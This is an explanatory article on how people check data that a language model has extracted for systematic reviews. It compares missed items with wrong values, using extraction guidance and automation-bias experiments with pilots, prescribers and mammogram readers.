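# Missing Items and Wrong Values: What People Overlook When They Check Machine-Extracted Study Data

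## How study data are extracted and checked

Data extraction is the step of a systematic review in which people copy the facts they need from each study report into a common form. A systematic review is a study of studies in which reviewers set a question, search for all the research that bears on it, select the studies that meet their criteria, and analyse what those studies found. Medicine adopted the method because ordinary expert reviews had proved hard to trust. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews, lists problems with expert reviews, including personal bias, patchy knowledge of the literature, and transcription errors by tired readers.

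When several studies have measured the same thing, reviewers often add a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the studies' numerical results into one estimate and usually gives more weight to the more precise studies. The calculation uses the numbers on the forms, so copying a number wrongly from the study report or leaving it out changes the estimate.

Until recently, people did nearly all of this copying. Review teams increasingly give it to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask a person to check the output. The model can copy a value wrongly or leave out a result that the report contains. The evidence is mixed on whether a checker will catch the wrong value but overlook the missing result, although many people who work on reviews assume so and the assumption is plausible.

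### What goes on the form

The standard account of extraction comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care and sets rules for writing them. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describes the extraction form as the link between what the investigators reported and what the review will report. The form may be a sheet of paper, a spreadsheet or a page in specialised software, and it has places for the trial's design, patients, treatments and results. Each piece of information that reviewers want from a report is a data item. In a trial with two treatment arms, for example, the number of patients who bled in each arm is a separate data item.

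Most of the items that matter for a meta-analysis belong to outcomes. An outcome is an event or measurement that investigators record for each patient during or after treatment to judge whether the treatment works and is safe. The primary outcome is the one the investigators chose as their main test, and the others are secondary. A name such as "anxiety" is not enough to identify an outcome, so Li and colleagues want five things on the form: the name, the instrument (which anxiety scale), the metric (such as the final score or the change since the start), the way of summarising a group (a mean or a proportion) and the time of measurement. Trials often report the same outcome on more than one scale or at more than one date, so one word in the review's plan can correspond to a dozen numbers in the trial report.

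A subgroup result is an outcome that investigators report separately for some of the patients, such as those above a certain age. Reviewers who plan to compare subgroups need the full set of numbers for each one.

Adverse events are unwanted medical events that happen to patients during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. They are hard to extract. Li and colleagues point out that one report may use "tiredness" where another uses "fatigue" or "lethargy", so a text search can't replace reading. Many trials ask patients open questions ("Have you noticed any symptoms?"), so nobody can list in advance which events will be reported. Journal articles also tend to omit harms that appear in other documents about the same trial.

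Whether a form allows blank answers and whether its rows are fixed both matter for everything that follows. Li and colleagues advise against questions that an extractor can leave blank, and recommend answers such as "not reported" and "cannot tell". An empty cell is ambiguous because the extractor may have forgotten it, whereas "not reported" is a claim about the study report, and that claim can be false. Rows can be fixed for outcomes the review team specifies beforehand, such as mortality at one year. For adverse events, the extractor has to add rows while reading, because the team cannot list in advance every event that forty trials might mention. An extractor who misses an event adds no row, and the finished form looks complete.

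### Three ways of working

In the most demanding arrangement, two people independently read the report and each fill in a blank form, then compare the forms. According to Li and colleagues, most disagreements come from a slip by one of the two and are easy to resolve. A third person can arbitrate the rest, or the team can write to the trial's investigators. The comparison will probably reveal a result that one extractor overlooked, but not one that both overlooked.

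In a cheaper arrangement, one person extracts the data and another compares the completed form with the report and corrects it. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol not yet peer reviewed, describes this as an option for teams short of money or time. Under the protocol's description, the checker verifies both accuracy and completeness, which includes looking for missing items. Li and colleagues cite one study in which this arrangement left more errors than independent extraction did.

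In the newest arrangement, a language model fills in the form and a person checks it. The same protocol uses this arrangement. The team first writes a codebook that defines the 70 data items to extract from each trial, then turns it into instructions for the model (here Claude Sonnet 4.6). It tests the instructions on ten trials, compares the model's answers with the team's agreed answers, and revises the instructions, which then stay fixed. For each of 100 further trials, one team member uploads the article and any supplementary files the team has already identified as relevant, and the model returns its entries. Another member then checks the entries against the same documents. The model has access to a supplement only if someone finds and uploads it.

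When Li and colleagues last revised their chapter, in October 2019, most extraction tools only highlighted sentences that might contain an item, and a person still read the sentences and filled in the form. Each tool covered between one and seven kinds of item. A language model can fill in the whole form, so the person checking it, like a second reviewer checking a colleague's extraction, sees a completed form before reading the report.

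People also make errors when they extract data unaided. Li and colleagues cite one study that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, although its authors judged the impact to be low, and another that found substantial errors in at least 7 of 27. They add that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect such errors afterwards.

### What Cochrane asks for

Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, part of its current conduct standards, requires at least two people to independently extract outcome data from every study. For study characteristics, such as the setting or the patients' average age, the same practice is "highly desirable". Review teams must also use a form that they have piloted, and must compare the size and direction of the effects in their review with those in the original reports. This comparison helps catch wrong values, but not results that are missing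 from the review.

The rules on AI are newer and looser. Flemyng (2025) set out a joint position for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, all of which oversee reviews. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) reduces it to four expectations. Review authors remain responsible for their work. They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must report the use openly, and a human must oversee it. Cochrane has required a statement on AI use in intervention reviews since 5 January 2026 and in all other types of review since 4 May (*Author Digest, March 2026*, 2026).

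How much checking counts as oversight is less settled. The joint position rests on a set of guidance papers known as RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), which sort AI uses into categories. Two of them concern extraction:

- *Human verification required.* People must check the output carefully before use. As Cochrane reproduces the definition, this typically means that a person reads, and possibly amends, the entire output.
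- *Requires validation within the review.* The team must measure how well the tool performs on its own review, and may use the output if the performance is adequate, for instance comparable to that of people.

Flemyng's 2026 article allows either verification or validation for any tool built on a language model. But Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, and Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, call for validation of any use of AI in data extraction. Validation requires something to compare the output with, so on this stricter reading a person's check of the finished form is not enough by itself. This matters in practice because someone can read the entire output, as verification requires, and still not learn what is missing from it.

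### Recall, precision and the reference standard

A reference standard is an extraction that people make with special care and use to score other extractions. Suppose the reference standard for one trial contains 20 data items. A machine's form shows 16 of them, of which 14 match the reference standard and 2 do not. The other 4 are missing from the form.

Recall is the number of correctly extracted items divided by the number that should have been extracted, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Precision is the number of correctly extracted items divided by the number on the form, here 14 of 16, or 87.5%. Medical papers usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". The two wrong values lower both figures, while the four missing items lower only recall. A form can therefore have perfect precision and still lack half of what the review needs. Anyone with the form and the report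 can calculate precision by checking the 16 entries, but calculating recall also requires knowing that 20 items should have been extracted.

Not all studies count errors the same way. The abstract of the protocol for testing Claude defines positive predictive value (precision) as the proportion of extracted elements that are correct, as above. Its methods section, however, counts incorrectly extracted elements as false negatives, along with items wrongly marked as absent. Under the usual formula, correct items divided by correct items plus false positives, the machine in the small count would then have a precision of 14 out of 14. Comparing published precision figures therefore requires checking how each study defines precision.

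The reference standard can also have gaps. In the same protocol, two teams extract data from each trial, one with the model and one without, and a senior colleague who does not know which team produced which answer rules on every item where they differ. Those rulings are the reference standard. Nobody examines the items on which the teams agree. This saves a great deal of labour and is reasonable for comparing two methods, but it cannot reveal what both methods miss. If both teams enter "not reported" for a result that the article contains, the study will record agreement.

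Cochrane has set numerical limits for acceptable performance in one project. Gartlehner and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, plan to compare AI tools with ordinary human work in real Cochrane reviews. Flemyng lists the stopping rules for extraction. The project will drop a tool if its recall is below 92%, if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its recall is below 97%, or if it makes major errors in more than 3% of cases. These limits apply only to that project, and Flemyng says the field has not yet agreed on what is good enough.

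### An example trial

An invented trial compares a drug with a control treatment in 1,000 patients, 500 in each arm. A review team wants five results from the trial's report, which consists of a journal article and an online supplement. A language model has filled in the data extraction form.

| Result | In the trial's report | On the machine's form |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | In the article | Correct |
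| One secondary outcome | In the article, as means with standard errors | Standard error entered as the standard deviation |
| The other secondary outcome | On page 8 of the article | "Not reported" |
| Subgroup result by age | In the article | No row |
| Serious bleeding | Only in the supplement: 30 patients on the drug, 12 on control | No row |

The second line makes a common mistake by recording a standard error as a standard deviation. A standard deviation describes how much individual patients differ, while a standard error describes how uncertain the group's average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 500 patients in an arm, that square root is about 22.4, so the form shows a spread about 22 times too small. The number does appear in the article, so a checker who only looks for matching digits will find a match.

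Serious bleeding affected 6% of the patients on the drug and 2.4% of those on control, but nothing on the form indicates this.

A member of the review team then checks the form against the trial's report, and may miss some of these faults.

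## What counts as an omission and what as a commission

The machine introduced all four faults on the example trial's form, and the checker may catch each one or let it stand. Since the 1990s, psychologists who study automation have had names for the two ways of letting a fault stand. Skitka defines them in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive or warning without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both errors to automation bias, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

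"Omission" and "commission" both describe errors a person makes. If an automated aid misses a failing engine but the pilot sees it on a gauge, the pilot has not made an omission error. Writers on data extraction often use "omission" differently. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which checks a model's extractions from hospital discharge summaries, uses it for an item the model left out. Separating the machine's errors from the person's gives a four-part scheme.

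| What is wrong with the form | Machine error | Human error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks something that the trial's report gives | Missing item | Omission error |
| It shows something that does not match the report | Wrong value | Commission error |

A fault in the extracted data can lead to a human error, but a checker who finds the fault makes no error. Skitka scored omissions leniently, counting an error only when the participant did not respond, because even a wrong response showed that the participant had noticed something. By that rule, a checker who notices that serious bleeding is missing but copies the wrong number from the supplement has made an extraction error, not an omission error.

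Whether an error is called an omission or a commission depends on what the software showed, not on whether the person acted. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed from lists of drugs with software that raised alerts. Prescribing a dangerous drug when the software raised no alert was an omission error, and withholding a safe drug because of a false alert was a commission error. Data extraction needs the same convention because in both errors the checker leaves the form as it is.

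The word "because" in the definition of an omission error is harder to apply. People also overlook results when they work without a machine, so a checker who misses a result might have missed it anyway. Skitka dealt with this by giving the same events to people who had no aid. Commission errors in her sense can't occur without an aid to follow, but unaided extractors produce the same wrong numbers, including standard errors recorded as standard deviations. A count of faults left on checked forms is therefore an upper limit on the errors that the machine's output caused. Only a comparison with people who never saw that output can show the actual number.

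### From the cockpit to the study report

In the flight experiments, as in extraction, the aid was usually right, participants knew it could fail, and they had another source to check it against. But that source was very different from the one used in extraction. The aid's messages appeared in one corner of a screen that also showed the gauges and a map, and participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. They could spot either kind of failure at a glance, because they would see a gauge in the red with no message or a message about a gauge that was in its normal range. Only three kinds of event called for a response, and participants had practised all of them.

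A checker works from a study report, where participants in the flight simulator worked from gauges. To test a displayed number, the checker looks for one thing in the report. To establish that nothing is missing, the checker has to go through the whole article and its supplements with the review's plan in mind. The two checks took about the same effort in the simulator, so their unequal effort here is a good reason to expect checkers to do worse on missing items, although this is an inference from the layout of the task and no flight experiment measured it. Other differences favour the checker. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the participants were also busy steering, whereas the report remains available for as long as the checker needs it.

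Electronic prescribing lies somewhere in between. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment could open a drug reference from the prescribing screen, but they had to look up the information and interpret it. They also had a fixed list of drugs to consider, which a checker looking for adverse events does not have.

A trial report may contain several right answers for the same data item. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared the numbers that three reviews of hip replacement had taken from the same trials. They separated errors, where the number matched nothing the trial had reported, from differences of selection, where the reviewers had chosen among several usable numbers. Errors made up 8% to 17% of the numbers compared, and differences of selection 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and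 the review. A later review of such studies, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gives this study's error rate as 8% to 42%, which counts defensible choices as mistakes. Any scheme for coding extraction errors needs a category for such disagreements. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* has a separate label, "ambiguous", for cases its clinicians could not call right or wrong.

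### Sorting the faults of the example trial

The standard error entered as a standard deviation is a wrong value, and a checker who accepts it makes a commission error, even after looking the number up and finding the same digits in the article. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people followed incorrect advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

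The subgroup result and the serious bleeding figures are missing items, and a checker who does not add them makes omission errors. The bleeding figures count as missing even if nobody gave the model the supplement, because their absence harms the synthesis just as much. Someone scoring only the model, rather than the model and people together, could reasonably exclude items from documents the model never received.

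The remaining case is the secondary outcome marked "not reported" although it is on page 8. It fits both rows of the scheme because it is missing from the form and the form also displays a false statement about it.

### Hard cases

There is no agreed way to sort such cases. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) note this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, and devised four types of their own: missing, incorrect, fabricated and other. Their two reviewers agreed on 76% to 87% of the outcome cells, depending on the model, but this measured only whether a cell contained an error, not which type.

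One solution is to allow two codes for one fault. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, for a system that answers questions about scientific papers. They derived 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers, then tried the resulting schema with ten more scientists, who judged answers about papers they had written. The schema treats correctness and completeness separately, so an answer that is both incorrect and incomplete gets both codes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues made this distinction because the remedies differ. Incorrect answers call for checking numbers and citations, and incomplete ones for prompting the system for details or listing what an answer must contain. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) similarly assigns up to two error classes to each extracted record.

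Those scientists were judging paragraphs, but most cells on an extraction form hold a single number. If that number is wrong, the right one is absent, so using both codes freely would count every wrong value as a missing item too. A sensible limit is to add the second code only when the wanted result appears in a different place in the report from the displayed one. A mistyped digit would then get one code, because the checker can already see the correct digit, while a number from the wrong date would get both, because the checker still has to find the right number.

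The following codes apply that limit. They assume that the trial's report does give the item and that the review wants it.

| Case | Machine error | Human error if the checker lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cell | Missing item | Omission |
| False "not reported" | Missing item, tallied separately | Commission, tallied separately |
| Row that never existed | Missing item | Omission |
| Mean without its standard deviation | Missing item (the standard deviation) | Omission |
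| 6-month result entered as the 12-month one | Wrong value and missing item | Both, counted as one event |
| Adverse event folded into "other" | Missing item | Omission |

A checker who sees a blank cell can tell from its label what to look for. This probably makes a blank cell easier to catch than a missing row, so coders should record which of the two they found. They could disagree about how to classify a blank if the team uses blanks to mean "not reported". Under that convention, the blank belongs with the false "not reported" entries.

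Martin-Boyle and colleagues give two examples of a false "not reported". Their system replied that a paper did not explicitly state which microphone architecture its authors had developed, although the paper's whole purpose was to explain that architecture. It also replied that a paper did not provide certain numerical results, which were in a table on page 8. They classify such replies as retrieval failures, separate from incorrect and incomplete answers. This classification helps a developer who wants to know which component failed, but a checker sees only the entry.

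By Skitka's definition, accepting a false "not specified" entry is a commission error, because the machine displayed something false and the person went along with it. But refuting the entry takes the same work as finding a missing item, since it gives no number to look up and the checker must search the article until the result turns up. Someone who classifies errors by the work involved could fairly call it an omission. False entries of this kind were the most common error in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. A study comparing how often checkers overlook missing items and wrong values could reach opposite conclusions depending on where it counted these entries, which is why they have a separate tally. Coders may also disagree on whether an entry is false at all. In the ChatGPT study, the model often answered "not specified" where an article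 gave only a p-value and the review wanted a measure of effect size. The team's codebook has to settle whether a p-value counts as an answer.

A missing row is the clearest case of an omission error, provided everyone agrees that the review wanted it. In a test on AI-written clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that changing the standard for what a note should contain raised the share of notes with a reportable omission from 27.8% to 96.5%. The review team should therefore write down what it wants before anyone sees the machine's output. An expert's extraction is a poor substitute for that list. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) counted models' omissions against what experts had written about the same papers, but it also found that each of the four models supplied between 51 and 62 pieces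 of information that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned.

One scientist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study worried that readers who had not read a paper closely would not know that an answer had skipped an important part of it. The scientists could notice such gaps because they had written the papers, but someone checking an extraction form usually lacks that knowledge of the paper.

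When an extraction gives a mean without its standard deviation, the simplest rule is to treat each number as a separate data item, so that the mean counts as correct and the standard deviation as missing. Published studies use other rules. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, on orthopaedic research, calls an entry that lacks its range "partially correct" and adds that a person can easily fill such gaps, but this assumes that the person notices them. The materials science study scores a value without the name of its material as a false positive, which lowers precision, although the error is an omission. Coders could also differ when the article gives only a standard error, from which anyone can calculate the standard deviation. It seems fair to count the standard deviation as missing if the codebook tells extractors to calculate it.

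A 6-month result in the 12-month row should be coded as both an omission and a commission when the report gives both results. Oami and colleagues would code it only as incorrect, since their definition of incorrect data includes a wrong time point. That is simpler, and defensible if the aim is only to count cells with errors. Carroll and colleagues found a real example in which one of the three reviews used a trial's deaths at six months (1 of 17 patients against 5 of 23) as one-year deaths, while the other two left the trial out of their one-year analysis. The trial had not reported a one-year figure, so the entry was a wrong value but nothing was omitted. Coders could still differ, because Carroll and colleagues classed it as a difference of selection but also called it excessive extrapolation. The row's label matters too. In the first case, if the machine had added a row marked "6 months",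 the entry would be correct and the only error would be the missing 12-month result.

Suppose the machine had put the 30 and 12 patients with serious bleeding into a row for "other serious adverse events". The total might be correct, but nobody could recover the bleeding figures from it. If the review's plan lists bleeding as an outcome, bleeding is a missing item. If the form also has a separate bleeding row, the "other" total is also a wrong value, because it includes patients who belong in that row. If the plan requires only a total, there is no error.

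Disputes about categories like this one are common and sometimes have no answer. In one trial that Carroll and colleagues examined, the three reviews counted zero, one and four revision operations among the same 60 patients. One review accepted only revisions of the implant, another included a "wound revision", and the third included operations on the other hip. Trials also use different classification systems for harms, as *Conducting separate reviews of benefits and harms could improve systematic reviews* points out, so an event may change category when it is entered on the form. *Accelerating evidence synthesis for safety assessment through ClinicalTrials.gov platform* tried to correct 1,497 trials with extraction errors in published reviews of adverse events, but could not correct 457 of them because the reviews had not defined the safety outcome clearly. "Ambiguous" is the right code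 for a disputed item when there is no written definition.

### Omission bias, selective reporting and missed studies

Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action when the outcome is uncertain, not a tendency to make omission errors. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, looked for it in a survey of 51 people, most of them in technical jobs. One record described an unpaid volunteer and had no entry for income. Of the 51 respondents, 34 chose to leave the field blank rather than fill in a value, although zero was plausible. AbdElazim and colleagues count this as bias, but in a systematic review leaving the field blank would often be good practice, because an extractor should not supply a number that the trial's report does not give.

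A checker with this bias could make either kind of error. Someone who suspects that a standard deviation is really a standard error, but leaves it because changing it feels risky, lets a wrong value through. In the flight experiments, the aid's false directives usually called for an action, and when Skitka gave students written scenarios, they tended to prefer acting to doing nothing. The commission errors in her experiments may therefore be partly due to the opposite bias, a preference for acting.

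The same survey tested whether its 51 participants would defer to a machine. They chose the most likely education level for a 35-year-old teacher, then saw an automated suggestion of "high school". Only 5 switched to it. This is mildly reassuring about commission errors, but the suggestion was implausible, and the participants had already chosen an answer, whereas a checker who starts from a completed form has neither read the source nor chosen a value.

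Selective reporting occurs when a trial's investigators measure an outcome but leave it out of the report or give only part of it. An entry of "not reported" is then true, and neither the machine nor the checker has made an error. The checker cannot recover the result from the report, but might find it in a trial registry or by writing to the investigators. *Conducting separate reviews of benefits and harms could improve systematic reviews* notes that it would be informative to learn that 80% of a review's trials had failed to report a particular harm. False "not reported" entries would inflate that percentage and make the machine's failure look like the investigators'. Whether a missing result is an extraction error or selective reporting depends on which documents the team treats as the trial's report. If serious bleeding appeared only in a registry, it would be a missing item for a team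 that had included registry entries and an unreported outcome for one that had not.

Studies that the literature search missed never reach extraction, so they have no form to check. But when the search finds one paper about a trial and misses another, the missed paper can lead to wrong values on the form. Carroll and colleagues describe a hip-fracture trial whose early paper gave results only as percentages, while the 13-year follow-up paper gave the number of patients in each arm. The Cochrane review had not identified the follow-up paper and used arms of 80 and 100 patients instead of 89 and 91. Nobody could have corrected these values from the early paper alone.

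## What experiments with pilots and prescribers found

In some experiments with automated aids, people made more omission errors than commission errors, but in others they made more commission errors. Omission errors should be more common throughout if people reliably catch false information on a screen but overlook what the screen leaves out. In an experiment that measured both types of error with and without an aid, which type was more common depended on whether one counted every error or only those that the aid added.

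### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marked point on the map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. It gave no message for six of the events and a false directive for another six.

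Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it overlooked only 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so nearly all of these omission errors came from having the aid. But the aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly half followed five or six. Commission errors were therefore the more common kind. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but an average of 2.44 misses works out at 59%, and only that figure fits the total scores.)

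Skitka's lenient scoring of the unannounced events raised both groups' results, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct button counted, the unaided students scored 82%.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%. Its directives were also right 94% of the time, and they guessed about 82%. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes may therefore have little effect. Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for unaided students. A review team using machine extraction could similarly make fewer errors overall but still make some that unaided extractors would not have made.

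Skitka's second experiment tested four ways of reducing both errors. In it, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false directives. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the false directives (54%). The first remedy was the partner, who helped monitor the screen while doing multiplication problems. The second was the word "Verify", which appeared beside every directive for half of the crews. The other two were forms of training: one group learned that they must check every directive against the gauges and map, and another also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. A comparison group learned only that they could check.

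Neither the partner, the "Verify" prompt, nor the order to verify significantly changed the number of errors of either kind. Students who were taught about the two errors followed fewer false directives, an average of 2.59 against 3.84 in the comparison group. They did not make fewer omission errors, even though the training had told them to watch the gauges and map when no message came.

This gives some support to the idea that silent faults are harder to correct, though it concerns how well people respond to training rather than how many errors they make. Even after training, students followed 43% of the false directives and crews as a whole missed 31% of the unannounced events. With 96 crews spread over several conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. The result for partners applies only to two people looking at the same aid, whereas two extractors who each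 start from a blank form have no shared display.

Students flying a simulator for course credit might be less careful than people who fly for a living, so in *Automation Bias* (1998) Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. In their simulator, the automation sometimes failed, without warning, to carry out a change such as a new altitude or heading. The pilots missed more than half of these failures. They also shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the other instruments showed it running normally. Afterwards, they tended to remember other signs of the fire that had never appeared.

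The pilots often made both errors. Comparing the two rates would be unfair because a fire warning is an emergency that pilots train to deal with at once, while the unannounced failures were routine. Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Skitka mentions a companion experiment which found that automation bias persisted when pilots worked in pairs.

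### Wrong advice and missing advice

The flight experiments mixed announcements with instructions, and both kinds of failure occurred repeatedly in the same session, so seeing one kind might have made participants more alert to the other. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) avoided this by giving each person only one kind of failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Two groups had an aid that was perfect for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group no diagnosis. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

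Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid gave no diagnosis took longer, but their accuracy fell only modestly. Wickens and colleagues conclude that wrong advice is the more serious problem and recommend that aids indicate when they are less certain. They also note that earlier research on alarms, as opposed to diagnostic aids, had found false alarms more harmful than missed ones.

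This is direct evidence against the claim that people handle displayed errors better than silent ones, at least for diagnosis. How far it applies to extraction depends on whether participants could tell that advice was missing. If they knew there was a fault and saw no diagnosis, they were like a checker who sees a blank cell rather than one whose table lacks the whole row. The group without advice worked more slowly but fairly accurately, which suggests that people can fill a gap they have noticed, but noticing the gap is a separate skill.

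### Prescribing

In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees each worked through nine invented cases. Each case came with a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no alert software and served as a baseline for both errors. In three others, the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In the last three, it raised no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

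The following percentages are shares of the cases that students completed, not shares of students.

| Alert software | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Failing | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the software failed, omission errors were more common than commission errors (77.8% against 64.3%), as people usually assume. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because Lyell and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only when they interrupted the student with another task. Without interruptions, the gap was about 10 percentage points for short drug lists and 11 for long ones, which could have been due to chance.

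The order reverses when the failing software is compared with no software, because commission errors rose more than omission errors. Commission errors rose by 56.9 percentage points, from 7.4% to 64.3%, while omission errors rose by 28.7 points, from 49.1% to 77.8%. Students often missed dangerous drugs even without software, but they rarely left out a safe drug unless an alert prompted them to.

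A team that wants to know what faults remain in its checked data needs the total error rates, whatever caused the errors. A team deciding whether to use a machine at all needs to know how much the machine adds to those rates. The claim that checkers overlook missing items more than wrong values could hold for the total rates but not for the increase caused by the machine.

The added harm also differed partly because unaided students already made more errors on dangerous drugs, which left less room for an increase. They missed 49.1% of these drugs, so failing software could add at most 50.9 percentage points. It added 28.7, or 56% of the possible increase. For safe drugs it could have added 92.6 points and added 56.9, or 61%. If the software never corrected a mistake that a student would otherwise have made, it turned about the same share of correct decisions into errors in both cases, so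 neither kind of failure was clearly worse by this measure.

Putting a false alert and a missing alert in the same case creates another difficulty. A student who had just removed a safe drug because of the false alert may have felt that the case was solved and looked less hard for the dangerous drug. Lyell and colleagues did not test a missing alert without a false one. Extraction forms also often contain both wrong values and missing items, so a checker who finds a wrong value might feel that the form has been checked, but this is a guess by analogy.

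Lyell and colleagues warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check every alert against the drug reference, but the software was wrong in half of the cases in which it was running. Longer drug lists and interruptions made no difference to automation bias. This is only weak evidence that complexity is harmless, because unaided students did about as badly with three drugs as with eight, which suggests that the longer lists were not much harder.

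### Mammograms

Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is closer to looking for missing items than flying or prescribing is. The reader has to search the whole image without knowing whether there is anything to find. Detection software marks suspicious areas, and the reader can easily miss a cancer it leaves unmarked. Lyell and colleagues cite two studies of such software as evidence of omission errors.

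*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, compared 20 readers who judged 60 sets of mammograms with marks from detection software and 19 who judged the same images without the software. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software had failed on an unusually large share. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Differences between the two groups of readers could explain part of this gap, and software in ordinary use would fail less often than on this selection.

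In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a larger set of readings. The software slightly helped most readers detect the easier cancers. But the six most skilled readers detected about 15 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, perhaps because they had the most to lose by searching less thoroughly than usual.

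These studies show that marks on an image can make people search less for anything unmarked, which is the effect people fear in data extraction. They don't show that this problem is worse than accepting false marks, because neither study was designed to compare the two errors on equal terms.

### Attention, and looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, offer one explanation for both errors. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Psychologists had mostly studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both. People with several things to do take attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They then make an omission error when the machine gives no message and they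 don't look for themselves, or a commission error when it gives a false message and they don't look for contrary evidence.

This account fits the finding that both errors occur among experts as well as novices, but it does not predict that one will always be more common. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since training reduced commission errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

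Skitka had similarly concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check. She had tested a rival explanation, that people see the contrary evidence but give it less weight because it doesn't come from a computer. She gave 200 other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft scenario, for example, the computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing, and students read how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), answers in the three scenarios averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Students mostly chose the more reliable source when both recommended some action.

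But students were told in the scenarios what the gauges showed and then tested on whether they had understood, so they could not look at the contrary evidence and fail to take it in. That failure did occur in a later pair of experiments.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid displayed a diagnosis. To verify it, participants had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its readings for ten seconds. The computer logged which of these each person opened.

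In the first experiment, 18 participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but the other 11 had. Participants who rejected the diagnosis slowed down sharply on readings that did not fit it, whereas these 11 spent no longer than usual on them. They had looked at the readings without registering that they did not fit the diagnosis.

The second experiment, with 88 new participants, tested this directly by stopping the simulation as soon as a person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. Only one person knew that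 the evidence contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall the readings. The numbers are small, but they agree with the timing data from the first experiment.

In data extraction, then, a record that a checker opened the right table does not prove that they compared the number. People can complete a check and still miss a displayed error, even when the value is easy to look up.

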